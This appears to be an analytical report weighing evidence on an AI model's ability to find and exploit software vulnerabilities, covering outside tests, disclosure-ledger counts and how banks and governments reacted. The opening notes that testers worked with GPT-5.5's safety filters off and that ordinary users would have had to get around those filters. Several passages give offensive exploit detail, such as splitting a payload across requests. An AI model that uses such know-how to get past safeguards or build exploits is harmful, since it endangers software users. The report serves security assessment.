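Sceptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5 had been on public sale without causing a catastrophe. But Wang and colleagues had special access with OpenAI's safeguards turned off, so the public release was a poor test of what the model could do. When they turned the default safeguards back on and used their normal prompts, OpenAI's filters blocked every attempt, 88% of them before the model had taken any action. An ordinary customer would have had to get around the filters to get the same help.

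### Finding flaws in websites and in Firefox

Anthropic also invited XBOW, a company that sells AI-run penetration tests (authorised attacks that show clients where their websites are weak), to test the model. XBOW ran versions of open-source web applications with known flaws and counted a flaw as found only if the model could demonstrate it. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Mythos for Offensive Security* that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the source code. The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 was smaller.

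The model's judgement was less impressive. In one XBOW test of whether models could tell if a script was safe to run against a client's site, Mythos Preview was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6. It often erred by applying the rules literally, while Opus 4.6 followed their intent. Mythos Preview was also expensive, and Ziegler found that spending the same money on longer GPT-5.5 runs often worked better.

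XBOW had a reason to praise Anthropic's models, because it wanted early access to them, and a reason to stress their limits, because it sells live-site testing, which Ziegler describes as a necessary addition to even the best model. But it recommended a competitor's model for many tasks, which a company trying to please Anthropic would be unlikely to do.

The largest outside result came from Mozilla, which fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, according to PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs*. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Security expert Bruce Schneier, who later became one of the model's critics, called 271 "an extraordinary number" in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in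 Firefox* (2026).

This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because Mozilla's own engineers had to understand and repair each flaw. But it does not show that Mythos Preview was twelve times better than Opus 4.6 at finding flaws. Mozilla had worked around the clock on the problem since February. It had also built a system that let the AI run code and reproduce each suspected flaw, which removed many false reports before anyone had to read them. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* also credits "other AI models" for the company's wider effort. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Mozilla said it had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, so only the number of flaws the model found was new.

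Other companies had more trouble with false reports. The security company Tenable spent more than 500 hours testing the model. Its *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* describes the findings as noisy and in need of heavy checking, and estimates that continuous scanning could cost $500,000 a year per employee.

Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI points out that such results may partly reflect more searching, which Anthropic's free credits paid for. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

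### Small models and the FreeBSD flaw

The best-known attempt to test that idea came from AISLE, a start-up whose AI system finds and repairs software flaws. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Fort, isolated the relevant code from flaws that Anthropic had presented in April and gave it to small, cheap models. Most were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. All eight detected the FreeBSD server flaw. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens, compared with at least $25 for Mythos Preview.

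If a model that any criminal can download recognises Anthropic's best example, keeping Mythos Preview off the market protects people less than Anthropic suggested, and defenders have less reason to wait for access. Fort argues that defenders can run cheap models over all their code instead of relying on an expensive one to look in the right places. He compares the cheap models to a large team of competent detectives who can check every room, and the expensive one to a single genius who must choose which rooms to enter. He expects the team to find more.

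The OpenBSD flaw, which involves numbers that restart from zero, was much harder for the small models. One of the eight, GPT-OSS-120b, explained the whole flaw and proposed nearly the same fix as OpenBSD's developers. Kimi K2 partly succeeded. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, called the OpenBSD code "robust to such scenarios".

However, recognising a flaw in a short excerpt is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system. Fort gave his models the faulty function itself, often with hints. One hint was to consider "wraparound behavior", which is the key to the OpenBSD flaw. He acknowledges that his results are an upper limit on what the models would achieve in a fully automatic search, but argues that a good scaffold, the software and instructions around a model, can narrow the search. Anthropic's scaffold did some of this narrowing, but only to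 a whole file, which is much larger than a function, and it gave no hints.

False alarms are a more serious problem for Fort's argument. A program that called every piece of code vulnerable would also have detected the FreeBSD flaw eight times out of eight. After Fort published the results, a reader named Chase Brower reported that one of the models still flagged the repaired code as vulnerable. Fort then ran six of the models three times each on both versions. All six found the flaw every time in the old code. On the repaired code, GPT-OSS-120b correctly called it safe three times, Qwen3 32B twice, Codestral once and the other three never. Cheap models that search everywhere would raise many such false alarms, and someone would have to check them.

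Fort also asked the models only to describe how they would attack the FreeBSD flaw, not to build a working exploit. Their general plans were sensible. The difficult part was that the attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions and the flaw left room for only about 304. Mythos Preview split the instructions across 15 separate requests to the server. None of the small models thought of this, though some suggested other ways around the limit, which Fort did not test. He accepts that Mythos Preview may stand out at writing exploits, but argues that defenders mostly need to find and fix flaws.

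According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, the company Vidoc Security ran a second replication with larger models, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, in an open-source programming tool. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts and GPT-5.4 in none. Both models found the certificate flaw in the encryption library Botan every time. In another library, wolfSSL, they picked out the right code but were wrong about the rule it broke. Scanning a file cost less than $30.

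The Opus 4.6 result probably challenges Anthropic more than the small models' results do. It supports Zack Korman's suspicion that the older model could also have found the OpenBSD flaw. But Vidoc had the advantage of knowing which flaws it was looking for and could choose its files accordingly, whereas Anthropic had to search without knowing whether there was anything to find.

### AISLE's own discoveries

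After the US government's order of 12 June cut customers off from Anthropic's new models, Fort returned to the subject, this time with real discoveries. He argues in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that defenders do not need those models. By his count, AISLE found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after FreeBSD's developers had patched the flaw Anthropic had showcased, which left the two companies tied at three each.

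He also counts 23 vulnerabilities disclosed in three releases of OpenSSL, the encryption software behind much of the web. AISLE found 20 of them. The April release credited AISLE with five flaws and Anthropic with one, which AISLE had reported 63 days before Anthropic did.

These finds address the complaint about excerpts. AISLE used widely available models to search real software for flaws nobody had described, and the software's maintainers confirmed its reports. So finding serious zero-days did not require Mythos Preview.

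However, they don't show that AISLE's system is as good as Mythos Preview. Nobody outside the companies knows how much time and money each spent on FreeBSD or OpenSSL, and most of Anthropic's findings were still secret. AISLE's system also doesn't write exploits, and Fort doesn't claim to match Mythos Preview at that.

AISLE has a commercial interest in Fort's main conclusion, that the system around a model matters more than the model, because its business is such a system. But other testers also found that the system matters. Mozilla relied on software that could reproduce each suspected flaw, and Ziegler calls a model "a brain without a body". Neither company concluded that the model made no difference.

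### The curl scan

Another much-quoted result concerns curl, a program that transfers data over the internet. It has perhaps thirty billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions, according to daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), a post on the blog of curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg. He accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation, but the access was delayed for weeks, and eventually someone who already had it scanned curl for him.

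The report reached Stenberg on 6 May and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. He and his security team agreed with only one, which they rated as low severity. Three others were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also explained about twenty bugs that were not vulnerabilities, with hardly any mistakes.

Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools, including AISLE's and one from OpenAI, had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl. A dozen or more of these were probably for confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos Preview was "primarily marketing" and said he saw no sign of it finding flaws in a more advanced way than the earlier tools. He added that curl was only one project and that the model might do better on others.

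The usual reply is that curl was an unfair test because people and machines had already examined it thoroughly. Stenberg agrees that the first AI tools had easier bugs to find. Epoch AI suggests that earlier tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could.

By late May, Stenberg's team had twelve confirmed curl vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, a record for the project, and the Mythos Preview scan had found at most one of them. The comparison is rough because some of the reports may have arrived before the scan, and because many researchers had searched curl repeatedly, while Mythos Preview was used for only one scan. Still, the scan's short list of findings can't be due only to curl having few flaws left.

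Stenberg still sees a danger. He writes on daniel.haxx.se that all modern AI models are now good at finding security flaws, and that projects that don't use them give attackers time to find the flaws first. By late May he was receiving more than one security report a day, about double the 2025 rate, and most were of high quality. He objects to crediting one model with an ability that many models have.

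### Schneier's objection

Schneier's main complaint was that Anthropic had published too little. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an April essay in Schneier on Security, he and David Lie compare Anthropic's examples to a highlight reel. Anthropic reported how often its contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings, but not how often the model flagged sound code. Without that figure, outsiders could not tell whether the model reduced experts' work or added to it.

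Anthropic had a good reason not to disclose unpatched flaws, but that reason does not apply to a false-alarm rate, which would not help an attacker. Schneier and Lie were right about this in April. The evidence from outside testers on false alarms is mixed. Tenable complained about false reports, and three of the five vulnerabilities reported in curl were false alarms. But XBOW found that Mythos Preview rejected false reports better than many earlier models, though it sometimes rejected real ones. Epoch AI considers fewer false alarms one of the model's main advantages in finding flaws.

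Schneier went further on 8 June, two days before Amodei's essay. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he criticises Anthropic for refusing to release details and asking people to "trust us". He also writes that it is "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. He cites no test for this claim, and XBOW's results contradict it, at least for Opus 4.6. The missing data make it equally hard to prove or disprove that Mythos Preview is better.

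Others suspected a commercial reason for the limited release. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was waiting until it had enough computing capacity to serve more customers. That might explain the delay, but it isn't evidence about how good the model was.

In their April essay, Schneier and Lie expect the problem to lead to regulation eventually, and they do not use these doubts to argue against it. They call for independent audits and mandatory publication of performance figures, and they object to a private company deciding alone which critical systems to defend first.

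### Capable, but not unique

Amodei's first claim, that Mythos Preview can find serious flaws and work out how to exploit them, holds up well. Mozilla's fixes support the claim that it can find flaws, and ExploitBench supports the claim that it can exploit them. Fort himself writes that the model is almost certainly capable "to an outstanding degree". But nobody outside Anthropic had shown it defeating a well-defended network. ExploitBench also stopped at V8, so it does not confirm Anthropic's report of an attack from a web page to the core of a visitor's operating system.

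AISLE and others had found serious zero-days with widely available models, so Mythos Preview was not unique in finding flaws. It may have found flaws faster or with fewer false alarms, but there was no fair comparison at equal cost. In writing exploits, it had a clear lead on V8 and a smaller one across ExploitGym, but GPT-5.5 did better on Linux.

Amodei's claim does not require Mythos Preview to be unique, and he presented it only as an example. A rival as strong as GPT-5.5 helps his case for rules that cover every developer. The doubters' evidence is more of a problem for his remedy, because a government can block the release of a new model but can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. AISLE's results suggest that some of these models can already help find flaws when the software around them is good enough. Testing before release could therefore slow the spread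 of exploit writing, where the newest models were still clearly ahead, more than the spread of flaw finding.

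## How many of the flaws were confirmed and fixed

When Anthropic announced thousands of serious flaws in April, it was counting what the model had reported. On 22 May, in an update on Project Glasswing, it published its first figures on how many of the reported flaws were real and how many had been fixed.

### The open-source count in May

Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model reported 23,019 possible flaws. Anthropic calls these "candidates", a term that covers every distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone checks it. The table tracks the candidates that the model rated most serious.

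| Findings on 22 May 2026 | Number | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 23,019 | |
| High or critical, in the model's own rating | 6,202 | 27% |
| Of these, findings that people had checked | 1,752 | 28% |
| Real flaws | 1,587 | 91% |
| Real flaws that the checkers also rated high or critical | 1,094 | 69% |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking. They found that most of the flaws the model reported were real, but they lowered the severity rating of almost a third of the real ones to medium or low.

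Anthropic projected from these results that the scan had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. People had checked 1,752 findings and confirmed 1,094 of them, or 62.4%. Applying that rate to all 6,202 findings gives about 3,870. This assumes that the 4,450 unchecked findings would be confirmed as often as the checked ones. Their rate may be lower, because Anthropic prioritizes the most severe findings. The projection also includes real flaws that someone else had already reported. Still, if the unchecked findings were confirmed only half as often, the total would be about 2,500, so "thousands" was a fair description.

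Anthropic also counted 530 serious flaws that it had reported to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. The 530 include 175 that Anthropic had passed on unchecked at the maintainers' request, so they are not all among the 1,094 confirmed flaws. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

### The partners' separate total

In the same update, Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software within a month. Its main example was Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic did not break the total down by company or state how many flaws the partners had fixed, so outsiders can't check the total.

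Some news reports merged the two counts. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* places the ten thousand flaws in the 1,000 open-source projects and adds that only 97 had patches. The 97 is the number of patched open-source flaws of any severity. Nobody has published a count of patched flaws for the partners.

Public records show that large companies began disclosing more flaws. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counted about 1,300 serious CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) from notable organisations in June, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview. Epoch AI (2026) later raised that earlier record to about 490, which would make June's figure about 2.7 times as high. It also cautions that part of the increase may come from more people looking for bugs. The rise fits the partners' claim,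 but we can't tell from it which flaws Mythos Preview found.

### What the disclosure ledger can show

For open-source software there is a better record, the ledger that Anthropic opened in May as part of its disclosure dashboard. It has an entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Garrity has audited it several times. His employer, VulnCheck, sells data on vulnerabilities and exploits, so it benefits from the attention his audits attract, but the ledger is public and anyone can repeat his counts.

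Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) examined the ledger in September, after Anthropic's update of 26 August. The dashboard then listed 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 were in the ledger. By Anthropic's most recent update, on 2 November, the dashboard's total had reached 37,966.

| Status in the ledger | 26 August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 191 | 193 |
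| Reported, but not marked as fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicate | 2 | 1,654 |
| Total | 2,736 | 7,349 |

Garrity pointed out that only 202 of the 26,153 findings in September, or 0.8%, were fixed. That doesn't mean the other 99.2% were false. People had reviewed only 5,008 candidates by then, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), and maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about. Of the 2,298 findings that Anthropic had reported, 8.8% were fixed, according to the ledger. Even that percentage measures the speed of repairs, since a real flaw can wait months for a patch.

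Garrity also questioned Anthropic's *true-positive rate*, the share of reviewed findings that prove to be real. Anthropic put it at 91.4%, yet the ledger had more withdrawn findings than fixed ones. Withdrawn findings made up 9% of the ledger, or 55% (245 of 449) if we leave out findings still in progress.

Neither percentage measures how often reports were false. Anthropic withdraws an entry when it retracts a finding, but also when the flaw was already known or when an edit changes the report's hash. Withdrawals will also be overrepresented among the early outcomes, because withdrawing an entry is much faster than fixing a flaw. Most findings that reviewers rejected probably never entered the ledger, because Anthropic had no reason to report them. The ledger therefore can't confirm or refute the 91.4% figure, which comes from the 5,008 reviewed findings, of which reviewers judged 4,576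 to be real.

The true-positive rate has a different weakness. It includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because the affected code is hard to reach. Anthropic itself calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact.

The rate also covers only the findings that someone reviewed. It had risen to 94.2% by November, but Anthropic had reported 3,225 of the 5,087 findings it sent to maintainers (63%) without an independent check. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) is therefore wrong to describe all the ledger's findings, apart from duplicates and withdrawals, as validated.

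Unchecked reports can be much less accurate. Stenberg's curl project had judged 25 of them by early November and accepted only six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Results from one heavily searched project can't be generalized to the other 679 on the dashboard, but the 94.2% figure doesn't apply to unchecked reports.

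### Maintainers' severity ratings

Garrity found that Claude's severity ratings were much higher than those of the software's maintainers. Of the findings that both rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%.

In November's ledger, the outside firms had reviewed 1,430 findings that Claude rated high or critical, and they agreed that 1,373 of them, or 96%, were high or critical. That is well above the 69% in May, probably because Anthropic reports the most serious confirmed flaws first, so the ledger contains few that the firms had downgraded.

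Maintainers know how people use their software and which attacks it is supposed to withstand. They may also be inclined to play down flaws in their own work. Garrity suspects that Claude gives generic ratings because nobody with expertise in judging severity wrote its instructions. He can't test this, since Anthropic doesn't publish the factors behind each rating.

The maintainers' figures also come from a small and unusual sample, because most maintainers rate a flaw only when they publish a security advisory. If their stricter judgement held for all the findings, they would agree with at most 56% of Claude's high and critical ratings on real flaws, and Anthropic's projection of nearly 3,900 serious flaws would fall to about 3,150 or less.

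### Two different counts of fixes

The ledger showed 202 fixed flaws in September, but Anthropic's dashboard on the same website showed 421 patched ones. The main ledger also had 82 CVEs, while the separate CVE list had 70. Garrity wondered whether Anthropic had used AI to compile the ledger and not reviewed it enough.

Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before it publishes the details, which could explain part of the gap. But by 2 November, 45 days had passed for all 421 patches, and the ledger listed only 217 fixed flaws. The dashboard's count had reached 629 by then.

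This undermines one of VulnCheck's main conclusions in November. Poireault reports that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September, from which Garrity concluded that "fixes have stalled". But the number of patched flaws on the dashboard rose by about three a day both from May to August and from August to November, so the ledger was probably out of date. VulnCheck's own research supports this, having traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. In April, VulnCheck had found only 40 that credited Anthropic's researchers.

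The dashboard's figure is also inexact. Anthropic counts any patch that appears after its report, even if the maintainers were already working on one. It may also miss some patches, because maintainers can fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic then relies on Claude to notice the change. By November there were 629 patches for 5,087 reported findings, or about 12%, up from 6% in May. That is slow progress for a programme that was almost seven months old.

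VulnCheck also misread the sharp rise in duplicates. It took them as a sign that other people were finding the flaws before Anthropic reported them. By Anthropic's definition, a duplicate in the ledger is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. (EconoTimes adds that the August ledger used the label "merged" instead, so the two figures are not directly comparable.)

The duplicates still took up maintainers' time. Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports by 8 October, but on 2 November it counted only 3,225, after recognising many as duplicates and withdrawing some others. Maintainers had apparently received many reports about flaws they already knew from another Anthropic report.

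### Why fixing is slower than finding

A model can search thousands of files in parallel, but most of the later work still needs people. To check a finding, Anthropic or an outside firm reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes a detailed report. The maintainers then have to understand the report, write a patch that doesn't break anything else and release it. Users then have to install the update, which the N-day study found can take weeks.

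In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low patch count. Many reports were still within the 90 days it normally allows before publishing a flaw, it had probably missed some patches, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason is weaker now because many reports have passed the 90-day deadline. Maintainers were already so overloaded in May that some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and many open-source maintainers are volunteers.

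Repairs go much faster when the people who find the flaws also control the code. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own software. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). These issues may include much smaller problems than the open-source vulnerabilities, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Still, the delay seems to come less from the difficulty of writing patches than from handing the work to a small group of outsiders.

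Project Glasswing's funding also favoured finding flaws over fixing them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model but donated only $4 million to open-source security organisations.

In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report all its findings at the pace of the first two months. Many candidates will turn out to be false or trivial, so the real backlog is smaller, but it has grown. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic's models produced almost 15,000 new candidates, while reported findings rose by about 3,500 and patched findings by 532.

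In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates and was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity". Its new service, OSS Scanner, sends the model's reports to projects that sign up, without human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes it as a service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Projects no longer have to wait for Anthropic's reviewers, but their maintainers have to check the reports themselves.

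### Why the delay is dangerous

The delay matters for Amodei's second claim, that models like Mythos Preview could disrupt banks, infrastructure and national security. A flaw does little harm while only Anthropic and the maintainer know about it, but it becomes dangerous if an attacker finds it, and more capable models make that more likely. Even after a patch is ready, users are exposed until they install it.

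Others seem to be finding the same flaws. By September, Garrity had identified 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic writes in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (16 November 2026) that it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, and that it no longer expects a flaw to stay private for 90 days. It gives no figures for this.

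So far, VulnCheck knows of attacks using only 2 of the 442 CVEs it has traced to Anthropic. Garrity sees this as evidence against the warnings about Mythos Preview. But these CVEs are flaws that researchers reported and then made public, so the count can't include attacks on flaws that are still secret. One would also hope to see few attacks if Project Glasswing were working.

From January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a high or critical flaw, and 45 days for other flaws. It is also giving maintainers another 30 days to deal with serious flaws already past the old deadline before it publishes them. A shorter deadline puts pressure on maintainers and lets users protect themselves sooner. But if maintainers still can't keep up, Anthropic will publish unpatched flaws, and attackers can read the details too.

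Anthropic will agree on separate timelines for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure systems. These are some of the systems Amodei worries about most, and their flaws may stay unfixed the longest.

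## How banks and governments reacted between April and June 2026

Officials' actions in the weeks before the essay are relevant to Amodei's claims that models like Mythos Preview could disrupt finance and infrastructure (claim 2) and that AI models are now strategic tools of states (claim 3).

### Warnings to American and British banks

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to a meeting at the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos Preview and similar future models and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). The heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo attended, OODA Loop reports. These details come from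 unnamed sources, but Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television, as Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) notes. Many of the bankers were already in Washington for an industry meeting.

Within days, Britain's Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, also held urgent talks with the government's cybersecurity agency. They planned to brief major banks, insurers and exchanges on the risks from Mythos Preview, according to a Financial Times report of 12 April carried by The Express Tribune (2026). The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a Bank of England forum in which firms and authorities prepare for disruptions, was to handle the briefing.

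After meeting on 22 April, the group described the industry as "prepared" for the new models, according to Bloomberg Government's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). Yet a day later, *BoE Pushes Banks To Combat Anthropic Mythos-Type AI Risk* (Davidson, 2026) reported that the Bank of England and the trade body UK Finance had told banks and insurers to use AI to strengthen their defences.

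The FCA, Bank of England and Treasury made the most detailed British request on 15 May, in their *joint statement on frontier AI models and cyber resilience*. They asked firms to make sure their boards understood the risks, to find and repair flaws faster, and to check software from outside suppliers, including open-source software. They also asked firms to limit what an intruder could reach and to be able to recover quickly. The authorities wrote that frontier models already exceed "what a skilled practitioner could achieve", at greater speed and lower cost. But they named no model and said they were not introducing new expectations.

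### Central banks without access

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, had a harder task because those banks could not use the model. Frank Elderson, the vice-chair of its supervisory board, said in May that lack of access was no excuse and made it "even more critical that banks step up and act now", according to The Star's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026). CPO Magazine's *ECB Warning to Euro Banks* reports that the ECB met with banks about the new models in late May, and that its vice-president, Luis de Guindos, said the banks were broadly not ready.

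In a speech on 3 June, *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI*, Elderson (2026) announced a letter asking the chief executive of every supervised bank to take protective measures. Elderson also explained how a cyberattack can disrupt finance even when the victim has plenty of money. In 2023 ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until it pays, hit the New York branch of the world's largest bank, the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China. The attack disrupted the settlement of US government bond trades, and the bank reportedly sent a courier across Manhattan with a USB stick to meet its obligations. An attack on a cloud or telecoms company that many banks use could do more damage. Elderson said no cyberattack had yet threatened the survival of a major bank.

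Officials elsewhere mostly watched and asked for information. Australia's central bank said it was consulting other regulators, and Japan's finance minister arranged to meet the country's biggest banks, according to Tech and Business' *Central Banks in Australia, New Zealand, and Japan Monitor Anthropic's Mythos*. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called the model an "unknown unknown" in a BBC interview quoted by index.vn. Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reports that Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, wanted all relevant institutions to have access so that the few given it would not gain an unfair advantage.

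Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, asked Anthropic to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators that he chairs. Anthropic agreed, according to the law firm CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026). The request shows that Bailey took the model seriously and that regulators needed Anthropic to tell them what the model had found.

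### Who had tested the model

Warnings from many countries are not many independent findings, because officials differed greatly in what they could check for themselves.

| Institution | Access or evidence before the essay |
|---|---|
| UK government | Its AI Security Institute tested the model and published results in April |
| US National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre | Access by April |
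| Large US banks with early access | Scans of their own systems |
| US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | No access in April |
| Banks in the euro area | No access in mid-May |
| European Commission | Agreement on access confirmed on 1 June |

The American entries for April come from Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, and PPC Land reports the Commission's agreement. CISA's position is surprising because the agency helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure.

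Bessent and Powell met the bankers before any outside tester had published results. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell writes that the meeting "undoubtedly" reflected Anthropic's earlier talks with the government about the model. This is the firm's inference, but the timing makes it likely.

Elderson seems to have relied on Anthropic's account too. He said that tools like Mythos "appear to be" more advanced in three ways: they find and exploit flaws faster, combine minor flaws into serious attacks, and turn patches into exploits. All three match results that Anthropic had published, and he cited no test by the ECB. News reports sometimes obscured this reliance on Anthropic. For example, The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days* attributes to regulators Anthropic's claim that the model can exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser.

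The British authorities had better grounds for their May statement. MLex's *UK financial services firms warned of frontier AI cyber risks* (2026) connects it with UK tests of both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But the AI Security Institute's network tests had no active defenders, so they are weak evidence about an attack on a large bank.

Bank supervisors also have good reason to warn early. Waiting too long may leave a bank unable to make payments, whereas warning about a danger that turns out to be small only leads banks to repair some old software sooner than necessary. A warning can be sensible even when the danger is unlikely, so it is weak evidence of how likely the supervisor thinks the danger is.

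The best evidence for claim 2 came from the banks. By mid-May, large US banks with early access were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses that Mythos Preview had found, according to a Reuters report that The Star cites. The report doesn't establish how many of these weaknesses an attacker could have used, or whether a cheaper model would have found them too, so Amodei's word "potential" fits the evidence.

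### The Pentagon's use of a blacklisted company

The evidence for claim 3 is stronger, because the US military used Mythos Preview while trying to stop doing business with Anthropic, the company that made it. Early in 2026 the Pentagon had demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or the development of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label it normally reserves for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued in March.

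The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, was nonetheless using Mythos Preview by mid-April, two unnamed sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). They did not know exactly how the NSA was using it, though most other organisations with access were searching their own systems for flaws. On 17 April Amodei met Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, to discuss the government's use of the model. British intelligence officials have said they had access to it through the AI Security Institute.

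Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said publicly on 12 May that the Pentagon was deploying Mythos Preview to find and patch flaws across the government while it continued to remove Anthropic's other products, Stone reports for Reuters. "They're not going to be a vendor to the Department of War," he said of Anthropic, using the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. But he called the model a "national security moment" and "the first of many", according to MeriTalk, and expected to use OpenAI's models in the same way.

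In early June the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help the agency use the model for offensive operations. Its two unnamed sources thought the model would be useful for breaking into networks in countries such as China or Iran. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) adds that it was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set the model up.

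The Pentagon had good reason to play down Mythos, because it was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security, and using one of them weakened that argument. Officials may overrate a product when they depend on the company's word, but the NSA could test the model itself. Michael said on 1 May that the agency and the Commerce Department were evaluating all frontier models, including Chinese ones, according to Stocktwits' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’*.

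This comes close to justifying Amodei's claim, though perhaps not his "beyond doubt". The confirmed use was defensive, and governments buy many security tools that are not considered strategic. Use in attacks on foreign networks would prove the claim, but only two anonymous sources reported it. Michael also thought Anthropic's lead was temporary, but this does not weaken Amodei's claim, which is about AI models in general.

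### The government's say in who got access

Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview. In late April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies, which would have brought the total to roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials were worried about security and whether Anthropic had enough computing capacity. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional users with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

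The worry about capacity suggests that officials wanted to protect the government's own use of the model. They had been pressing for more federal agencies to get access to it, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

On 2 June Anthropic announced access for 150 more organisations in 15 countries, about twice as many as in the plan the White House had opposed. It is unclear whether officials had changed their minds. The White House had influenced the decision through private talks, with no published criteria for who should get the model.

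### The executive order of 2 June

On the same day, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which Amodei welcomes in his essay. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals first with defence. It gives the Treasury 30 days to form a voluntary clearinghouse in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate how they find flaws and distribute patches. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools.

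For new models, the order gives agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework, so nothing was in force when Amodei published his essay. The framework would work as follows:

1. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, based on a classified test of hacking ability.
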